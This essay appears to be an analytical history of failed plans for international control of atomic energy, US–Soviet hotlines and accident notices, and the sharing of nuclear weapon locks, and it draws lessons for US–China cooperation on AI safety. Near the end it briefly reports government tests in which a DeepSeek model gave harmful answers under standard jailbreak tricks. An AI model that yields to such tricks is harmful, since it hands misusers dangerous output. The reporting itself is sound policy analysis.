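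Bush himself favoured openness. That month he and the chemist James Conant estimated that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant. Nobody forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

### The Franck Report and Truman's remark at Potsdam

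In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the government that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. The Franck Report argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would make other countries distrust any later American proposal for international control. It suggested first demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

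A panel of senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war. But it recommended that the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and invite their ideas on cooperation. The committee advising President Harry Truman then proposed that he tell Stalin the United States was working on the bomb, expected to use it against Japan, and wanted to discuss its control later.

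Truman told Stalin much less than that. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference near Berlin, he casually mentioned "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". He did not say that it was atomic or that he wanted to discuss it. By Truman's account, Stalin said he was glad and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan.

Stalin understood more than Truman realised. He had known about British bomb research since September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, had since passed Moscow detailed information from the American project. The Soviet marshal Georgy Zhukov later recalled that after Truman's remark, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, talked about speeding up their own work. The remark therefore gave Stalin almost no new facts, and it left out whether Truman would share control of the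 bomb, which was what Stalin's spies could least easily discover.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a semi-technical history of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why Groves, who was usually strict about secrecy, supported publication. He wanted to justify the project's cost and make clear what scientists could discuss in public, and he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

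He was wrong about that. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. The report showed how large an effort the bomb required and hinted at which methods worked. The first edition also mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" in the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, a build-up of by-products that slows the reaction. Groves cut the reference from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the omission.

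It is hard to say how much time the report saved the Soviets, because they also had Fuchs's information. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that without spying they would have tested their first bomb in 1951 or 1952, instead of August 1949. The report probably helped most by confirming what the spies supplied. A spy's drawing might have been planted to mislead them, but Soviet engineers could check it against the report, an official American book that anyone could buy.

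### Stimson's case for going straight to Moscow

Secretary of War Henry Stimson changed his mind about disclosure that summer. In a paper for Truman at Potsdam, Stimson advised going slowly until the Soviet Union allowed its citizens more freedom. By September he had decided that such a demand would only cause resentment. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he proposed that the United States, with British backing, approach Moscow directly with an offer:

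- All three countries would stop making and improving bombs.
- The United States would lock away the bombs it already had.
- Nobody would use a bomb in war unless all three governments agreed.
- The three would share peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Stimson accepted that this might help the Soviets get the bomb "a little sooner". He thought it would be worse to negotiate with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", since that would make the Soviets more distrustful and push them to work harder to catch up. He wrote that they would need between four and 20 years to build a bomb, and that how long they took mattered less than whether they were willing partners once they had it. He opposed starting with an international conference because he thought Moscow would not take small countries' proposals seriously.

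The memorandum did not cover inspections or penalties, and some of those who discussed it in cabinet on 21 September thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. His deputy, Robert Patterson, tried to correct this in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, writing that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing how to make the weapon.

Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, preferred a plan by Bush that went through the United Nations, partly, OSTI suggests, because it spared them from dealing directly with the Soviets on matters of substance. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission.

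### Why any national plant would be a warning

Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American proposal. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the committee's consultants, and Oppenheimer strongly influenced them. They completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in March.

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to address a weakness in inspection. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector who finds one still has to work out what its owner intends. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead directly to a bomb. Governments could still operate safer reactors with fuel the authority supplied. An inspector who found a government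 running its own uranium mine or separation plant could then treat that as a warning, whatever explanation the government gave.

If the inspectors faced the same odds as the intelligence service in the earlier sabotage example, about a third of their warnings would be correct. If the ban on national plants cut their false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, about 83 percent would be correct, even if the inspectors got no better at finding secret plants.

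The authority would also spread its own plants among several countries. If the agreement collapsed and each government seized the plants on its territory, no country would have them all.

The plan had serious gaps. It relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could undo this, and the method never worked as they hoped. They also did not say whether the United States would destroy its existing bombs or give them to the United Nations.

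### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. His version would have let private companies mine and refine uranium. He also wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, which would have revealed Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* points out that the consultants had deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement. Baruch demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it.

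Bernard Baruch presented the US plan for international control of atomic energy on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an immediate ban on atomic weapons instead. OSTI reports that Gromyko would discuss measures to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| First steps | Set up the authority and share information in stages | Survey raw materials, including Soviet ones | Ban the bomb |
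| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end | At the end | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who controls dangerous work | The authority, including all mining | The authority, but private firms can mine and refine | National governments |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The veto dispute received more attention than it deserved. Critics such as Acheson and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act without the Security Council, and that the only serious punishment was war. But Baruch had told Americans that his position on the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

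In autumn the Soviet position appeared to soften. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) describes cables between Molotov and Stalin. A Soviet scientific adviser had complained that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and on 9 November he approved Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. These bodies would still have been subject to the veto.

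In December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the United Nations never adopted it.

### Testing the explanations for failure

Each side wanted the other to take the greater risk first. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why Baruch's plan let the United States go on making bombs through most of the process. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 3 from a completed agreement but lose 2 if it revealed its sites and the Americans then walked away. It should reveal them only if it thinks the Americans are more than 40 percent likely to keep their word. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would take the risk by disarming first. If the Americans would gain 1 from a completed agreement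 but lose 4 by disarming alone, they should disarm only if they are more than 80 percent sure the Soviets will keep their word.

Smaller steps would have lowered both figures. In November 1945, Groves and Bush suggested a voluntary measure under which the United States would have needed time to prepare its bomb material before using it. The United States could have reversed such a step, but the Soviets could not have undone showing it a map of their secret sites.

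A better sequence would also have worked only if both governments wanted the final result, and Stalin probably did not. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had started a crash programme to build the bomb. Holloway thinks the cables show careful attention to the Soviet Union's public position rather than a belief that agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. That is a late recollection, but it fits what Stalin did at the time. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so American policy may have strengthened a decision Stalin had already made.

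American leaders were reluctant to make a deal. Truman lost interest in international control by mid-1946, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required large concessions. Much of their confidence that the monopoly would last came from Groves, who usually said the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss, so few people could challenge him. Secrecy also misled military planners, whose plan of January 1946 assumed 196 American bombs when there were about seven. If officials had expected the monopoly to last only four years, as it did, they would have had more reason to bargain with it, though perhaps also more reason to use force.

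Some Americans, including senior generals, wanted to use force against the Soviet Union, and this gave the Soviets a good reason to fear inspectors. An inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given American bombers a list of targets. Quarrels over Poland and Iran made the distrust worse, as did the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946. But even if relations had been friendlier, the same information could still have reassured one side and endangered the other.

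Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were enough causes to produce failure even without one of them. They think only very different circumstances could have changed the result, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or much less conflict over Europe. Of the four explanations, Stalin's decision is the strongest because it would have blocked even a fairer plan, though nobody can test this fully, since Washington never offered him one. Poor sequencing explains why Baruch's version was easy to reject, but not why the Soviets kept building.

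### When to speak, and who should do it

Bohr's timing was better than Truman's, because in 1944 the Soviet bomb project was still small and Stalin had not yet seen what the weapon could do to a city. An approach then might not have stopped him from building one, but it would have given away little, because his spies had already told him the main secret. By June 1946 he was committed to his own programme. The American lead, which made an offer valuable, was also shrinking, which is why a 1946 policy paper published by the State Department urged Washington to act before other countries had bombs.

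Bohr was a poor messenger because he could explain the danger but could not promise anything on a government's behalf, and his efforts made Churchill and Roosevelt suspicious of him. The physicist Szilard, who had helped persuade Roosevelt to study the bomb, published a letter to Stalin because he could not get the permission he needed to send it privately under the Logan Act, an American law against unauthorised diplomacy. Scientists from both sides began to meet regularly only after 1955.

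Stimson's direct approach to Moscow would have carried more authority than the talks at the United Nations, and it would have given both governments less reason to posture in public. Both used the United Nations talks partly for propaganda. But private talks between great powers can offend allies. Byrnes angered Britain and France when he negotiated with Moscow in late 1945.

Hiding a project from a rival with good spies achieves less than its owners think, and the rival also learns that they chose to hide it. An honest official statement can earn some trust, because the rival can compare it with what its spies report. But an official account of technical details also helps the rival decide which stolen documents to believe. In 1945 the United States shared the wrong information. The Smyth Report published useful technical details, but at Potsdam Truman did not tell Stalin what he intended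 to do about control of the bomb. A statement of intentions would not have been enough on its own, because Stalin had little reason to believe it. Stimson's offer to lock away the existing bombs would have given him evidence that was harder to fake, if the Soviets had been able to check it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Several writers draw lessons for AI from this history. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be more achievable than giving one body a monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and calls the power that countries lose through arms control largely symbolic. But Stalin's loss would have been more than symbolic, because he would have lost the secrecy that protected his plants from attack.

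Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the comparison is weak in important ways. Governments owned the early nuclear projects, whereas private companies develop most AI. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb did, but many of AI's dangers are still theoretical. A nuclear power gains little from more weapons once it can reliably retaliate, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. They also described AI as more open than the bomb project, but that is less true now than in 2021 because leading companies now keep their methods secret.

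The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would be especially hard to copy for AI. In 1946 an international authority could have taken over uranium mines and separation plants without disrupting much of the economy. But the chips and data centres that train the most powerful AI models also serve ordinary businesses, so finding them in national or private hands would not be a warning sign.

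## Hotlines and accident notices between nuclear rivals

The plans of 1946 would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, they tried a much more modest approach that required neither side to give up weapons. They set up ways to send incident notifications, messages in which one government tells another that a dangerous event has occurred and what it knows about it. They also adopted confidence-building measures, voluntary steps, such as announcing a test in advance, that make a rival less likely to misread what it sees. The table lists the five main agreements.

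| | What triggers a message | Who sends it, and how | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as a leader judges it | Heads of government, in writing | 11 episodes in the Cold War |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | A possible nuclear accident, a strange object on warning systems, interference with those systems, or a planned launch towards the other country | Either government, by hotline if urgent | Apparently no published count |
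| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | A close encounter, a planned hazard or a complaint | Captains, by flag, light or radio; navies, through attachés | Yearly reviews, with three gaps |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Any event that the two sides have agreed to report | Duty officers, at first by fax | 1,800 messages in the first nine months |
| Launch notice agreement, 1988 | A planned launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | Duty officers, at least 24 hours ahead | Apparently still in use in 2026; numbers secret |

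### A written line between leaders

In the early 1960s, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its urgent messages home by telegram. Its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger carrying them would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The hotline replaced the messenger with a teletype link, which printed typed messages at the other end. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each government promised to deliver any message promptly to its leader. Each wrote in its own language and supplied the other with machines that could print it.

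The Moscow-Washington hotline was originally proposed as a telephone line. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that officials feared a leader might lose his temper or phrase something badly, or that an interpreter might make a mistake. The hotline carried written messages instead, which gave both sides time to think.

The hotline's first serious test came on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59 that morning. President Lyndon Johnson replied at 8:57, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. An hour was quick for diplomacy, but it is about twice the flight time of a land-based missile between the two countries. A hotline can help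 in a crisis that unfolds over days, but a radar crew needs the explanation for a missile before it sees one.

The two leaders exchanged 20 messages in six days, including a retransmitted telegram between their foreign ministers. Johnson later told Kosygin that they had managed to ease the situation. Simon and Simon are more critical, noting that the line went unused for more than three weeks as the crisis grew, even though Moscow had helped cause it by giving Egypt a false report of Israeli troops near Syria. Once the war began, the leaders' messages could arrive faster than ordinary diplomats could gather facts. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating.

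The hotline was better suited to explaining a government's actions. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Washington used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the scene. It was the only exchange Washington began that week. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the two governments used the line again in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. Its contribution then is much less clear, because scholars have ready access only to the 1967 messages.

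### The duty to report an accident

The 1971 agreement, as given in the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, added a requirement that each government immediately tell the other about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. Each must do the same if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or suffer interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. A cyberattack on a warning satellite could fall under this rule, whoever carried it out. Each side may also ask the other for information.

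In 1983, Petrov dismissed a false alarm of the kind that the two sides seem to have meant accident notices to cover, but the Soviet Union kept it secret until after the Cold War. Telling Washington would have revealed that the Soviet warning system was unreliable.

India and Pakistan signed their own agreement on nuclear accidents in 2007. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) describe how India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile in March 2022, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before it crashed. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still believe it was a deliberate test or provocation. India's agreement to give notice of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, but officials could still have called. An early call might not have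 convinced everyone in Pakistan that the launch was an accident, but the two-day delay made that harder to believe.

### Rules and signals for ships

American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea throughout the 1960s, bumping ships and making mock attacks. The United States proposed talks in spring 1968, but the Soviet Union did not answer until November 1970. The two sides then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs handling the matter as a practical one, away from political attention.

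The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) bars crews from aiming guns at the other side's ships, firing flares towards them or shining searchlights on their bridges. A captain can announce a manoeuvre by flag, flashing light or radio. The message begins with the signal YV1, which means that a code agreed between the two navies follows. Each government also gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

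After an incident, the US Navy can raise it with the Russian naval attaché. Under the Navy's instruction, such an exchange is not a diplomatic protest. The crew's commanders submit a detailed report within 15 working days, preferably with video, and American officers use it at the annual review with the Russians.

Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. The agreement may not be the only cause, because relations between the two countries were also improving. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) provides more direct evidence. John Lehman, then secretary of the navy, said in 1983 that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised it at a review. The Americans changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

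The reviews also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused the Soviets of repeated violations against one ship, the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review in Moscow. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim the agreement had lapsed, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went but refused the usual lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

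The agreement covers submarines only on the surface, so it does not regulate the hunt for hidden missile submarines. It also does not apply in territorial waters. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American ones off Crimea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of warships to pass through Soviet waters. The following year their armed forces signed another agreement, covering dangerous encounters on land and in territorial waters.

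### Duty officers and missile tests

In the early 1980s, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow. The governments set up more modest centres in 1987. The State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that these centres have no role in managing crises. They pass on the notices that other agreements require, and their staffs meet at least once a year to sort out problems.

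The American centre is in the State Department and has staff on duty day and night. According to the department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), the two centres exchanged 1,800 messages in their first nine months. Almost all were routine notices under a new treaty that eliminated one class of missiles.

Either side may also send messages that no treaty requires. When US forces went on high alert after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the centre's staff told Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. Although the channel had no crisis role, it was useful then because trained people were already working at both ends.

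From 1988 the centres also carried notices of missile launches. Under the *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (FAS), each government announces the date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. If the missile will come from a submarine, the sender can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which explains the launch but gives little help to anyone hunting the submarine.

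Advance notice of a missile test is easier to believe than most promises, because the rival can check it with its own radar. If Russia announces that it will fire one missile from a test site towards an empty part of the Pacific, American crews can see whether the launch matches. They would have no comparable way to check a claim that an AI system had broken into a network by accident.

Alberque and colleagues report no known breakdown of the 1988 agreement. Russia said it kept sending notices after it stopped implementing the New START treaty in 2023, and it notified Washington before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in 2024. Most of the record is confidential, so their judgement that both sides still comply is based partly on neither side having accused the other of a violation.

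### The notice that did not reach the radar crews

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. Officers mistook the rocket for a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket then came down well away from Russia. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating, and it is unclear exactly where the notice got lost.

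An accident notice is useful only if it reaches the person watching the screen. Suppose it has to pass through five offices. If each office forwards it 95 percent of the time, it arrives 77 percent of the time. If each forwards it 99.5 percent of the time, it arrives 97.5 percent of the time. Frequent messages help because officials can discover that an office is unreliable when a routine notice goes missing, instead of during an alarm.

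The 1988 agreement covers only American and Russian strategic missiles, so it did not apply to the Norwegian rocket. Washington and Moscow tried to fill this gap with a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would have shared data from both countries' warning systems. They signed the plan in 2000, but the centre never opened. Alberque and colleagues blame arguments over funding, taxes and legal liability, along with a larger dispute over American missile defences. The 1988 agreement continued to work in the meantime.

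### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries since 2008. Karson and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China did not use the military link when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

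A side that wants to talk over the military link is also supposed to give 48 hours' notice. Alberque and colleagues note an exception for emergencies, but a call can still fail because China's Communist Party wants political control over any direct contact with the United States. A Chinese officer may not be allowed to answer until the party's leaders have decided what to say.

A government may also stay silent on purpose. By Fearon's standard, refusing a call shows anger more credibly than a statement does, because it puts both countries at risk. In its 2025 report on China, which Alberque and colleagues quote, the Pentagon complains that Beijing treats military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward" the United States.

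The military link has had some success. China started a call on it for the first time in 2019. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and Ruhl reports that General Mark Milley, the top US officer, used the link to reassure his counterpart. "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time," he allegedly said. Such a promise is hard to verify, but the US did not attack.

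### Does a hotline encourage risky behaviour?

China fears that safety arrangements would encourage the United States to take more risks near its coast. An American commander who trusts the hotline to keep an accident from escalating might send ships closer or more often. In a 2025 paper, the Chinese government called for lower nuclear risks and accused unnamed countries of "inciting confrontation and creating crises." Beijing believes the surest way to prevent a collision is for foreign forces to stay out of waters China claims.

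Suppose American and Chinese forces meet 100 times a year, and each meeting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious crisis. The chance of at least one crisis in a year is about 9.5 percent. A reliable hotline that halved the risk at each meeting would cut this to about 4.9 percent. But if the United States then doubled the number of meetings, the yearly chance would return to about 9.5 percent, and China would have twice as many foreign ships to deal with.

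The United States replies that its ships and aircraft are operating lawfully in international waters and airspace, and that dangerous Chinese manoeuvres create much of the risk. Alberque and colleagues argue that China deliberately raises the risk of accidents in disputed areas to keep others away. If so, a working hotline would reduce China's leverage.

The Chinese argument is logically sound, but there is little evidence that silence makes the United States more cautious. American patrols continued through years in which China often refused to talk, and Australian, British and German ships joined them, though nobody can know how many patrols there would have been with a reliable hotline. China has had a launch notice agreement with Russia since 2009, which suggests that it objects less to notices in general than to a formal arrangement with the United States.

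### What helped arrangements last

Historians can more easily tell which arrangements lasted than which prevented a war. If a notice stops an officer from misreading a launch, it may leave no evidence. Ruhl adds that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can rerun history without the hotline. An arrangement may also last because it requires so little that no government bothers to end it, though the changes Lehman described show that the naval agreement did affect how crews behaved.

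Most of the surviving US–Soviet arrangements gave their staff regular work. American officials originally wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies, a sensible way to make each message stand out. But the risk reduction centres sent more messages in an average month than the leaders exchanged on the hotline during the whole 1967 war, so their staff had far more chances to find faults. The centres' tasks were also narrow, so officers could send a launch notice without first agreeing about missile defence, a dispute that contributed to the failure of the joint centre in Moscow.

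Professional staff helped keep the naval reviews going in 1980 because each delegation had complaints that only the other navy could fix. Karson and Koh nevertheless recommend civilian hosts for any US–China channel on AI incidents, since Beijing tends to cut military contacts first. The two cases are compatible if a channel's survival depends on specialists running it and on leaders having little reason to suspend it as a punishment.

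Under a 1998 agreement, the US and Chinese militaries hold regular meetings limited to safe practices at sea and avoiding accidents. Officers have sometimes met as many as 40 times a year, but political disputes have repeatedly interrupted the talks. Routine, a narrow purpose and professional staff were not enough to prevent this, probably because the talks lacked a benefit that both sides valued about equally.

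By 1972 the Soviet Union had a large ocean-going navy, and Soviet and American crews harassed each other. By contrast, most dangerous US–China encounters take place near China, where Beijing may see more value in keeping American forces nervous. This comparison rests on very few cases, but one recent event supports it. In September 2024 China told the United States and several other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, which it had not done since 1980. This time a rival might have mistaken China's own missile for an attack.

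## Sharing safety technology with a rival

Hotlines and launch notices help a rival interpret an accident after it happens. A government can also teach its rival how to prevent accidents, but this means sharing technical knowledge. In the 1960s, for example, the United States explained to the Soviet Union how to put a lock on a nuclear weapon.

### A lock inside the weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rebellious officer without the code cannot set the weapon off. Early American locks used four-digit codes. Later ones used longer codes and shut down after too many wrong guesses. A thief allowed ten guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. Other devices prevent the weapon from exploding in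 a fire or plane crash.

The United States first wanted the locks to stop its allies from using American weapons without permission. In December 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

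President Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union, like the United States, to fit its nuclear weapons with locks against unauthorized use, because a missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one fired on Moscow's orders. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. American scientists reportedly also discussed them with Soviet colleagues in private. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that Washington could share the basic designs because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. The Soviet Union later fitted locks, though it is unclear how much they owed to what the Americans had shared.

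A lock can also stop a legitimate launch. If an attack kills the leaders who hold the code, or cuts their communications, the crews cannot retaliate. The US Navy left such locks off its submarine missiles for decades, partly for this reason. A state that already doubts its second-strike capability may therefore refuse a lock even if it is free.

### Russia, China and Pakistan

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American officials worried that someone might steal Russian warheads or bomb material. Russia already had locks, so the United States helped mainly with storage and transport. It supplied protective containers and safer railway wagons for warheads, and American engineers helped install sensors and accounting systems at Russian nuclear sites. The directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and in 1994 the governments agreed to exchange technical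 information on warhead safety and security. Some of the scientists already knew each other from 1988, when each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site.

Chinese weapons scientists asked about PALs in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused to share them because it feared revealing too much about the design of American warheads. American and Chinese laboratories did, however, work together for a few years on protecting nuclear material. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China was "eager to learn" when nuclear cooperation began. The laboratories' joint work stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapons designs. The two governments jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing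 in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, reports that their rivalry has since derailed official work in this field.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but not permissive action links (PALs), which lock a weapon against unauthorized use. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

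### Why contact matters

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He attributes the different results to the complexity of each technology, which determined how much contact was needed to transfer it. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex system requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, because much of what they know is not written down. The engineers have to trust one another, and their governments have to let them meet.

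In 1962 the Soviets needed only the idea of a lock on nuclear weapons. By the 1990s an American permissive action link (PAL) was integrated with the rest of the warhead's electronics, so explaining it usefully would have required much closer contact. Russian and American scientists had built enough trust to work closely on warhead security, but China and Pakistan had no comparable history with the American laboratories. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also notes that the lack of earlier contact hindered cooperation with both countries, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

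Contact between scientists is probably only part of the explanation. The danger of theft in Russia during the 1990s was unusually great, and Moscow needed American money. Washington had less reason to worry about theft in China, and the spying accusations of 1999 would have made cooperation difficult however well the scientists knew one another. Still, Ding's explanation helps account for why the United States helped the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War but refused China after it had ended, which political relations alone do not explain.

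### Secrets, boldness and rewards for building a bomb

American officials had three main reasons to hesitate. The first was that they might give away design secrets, a risk that depended heavily on how much detail they shared. The Soviets learned little about American warheads from McNaughton's speech, but a full account of a modern PAL might have shown China how the firing circuit worked. American officials could help protect a Russian storage site without discussing the weapons inside it.

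American policymakers also feared that a safer arsenal would make its owner bolder. RAND reports that this was one reason they refused to give Pakistan PALs, because they thought better control might lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Suppose a lock cuts the yearly risk of unauthorised use by 80 percent for each weapon that is ready to fire. Pakistan would then have to keep more than five times as many weapons ready before the total risk rose, which could happen if it normally kept only a few assembled. This fear applied less to the Soviet Union, which already kept many weapons ready, so a lock was more likely to reduce the danger there.

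The last concern was that technical help would reward countries for building nuclear weapons. This did not apply to the Soviet Union or China, which the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan is outside that group, and the treaty forbids helping such countries to make nuclear weapons. Lawyers could argue over whether a lock counts as help. But a lock seems a weak incentive, since no government would pay for a bomb programme and risk sanctions to get a better one. Harold Agnew, another former director of Los Alamos, told The New York Times that the United States should help any country that gets the bomb to acquire locks for it.

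### Which AI research rivals could share

AI safety research raises the same choice, and the United States has already decided to share some of this research. On 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

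American officials want Chinese models to be safer because people anywhere can misuse them. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, Foreign Affairs, 2026) cites US government tests of R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did. When testers used standard tricks to get around safety controls, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American systems.

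Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of technical research rivals could safely pursue together. They looked for four dangers in four areas of research: cooperation could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and shared protocols the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification checks claims already made, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model, so research on it need not make AI more capable. An inspector might still learn how a data centre is secured, and a rival might build a secret flaw into a jointly designed checking tool. The researchers suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Protocols are agreed procedures,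 such as rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly record what both sides already know, though governments may try to write the rules in their own favour.

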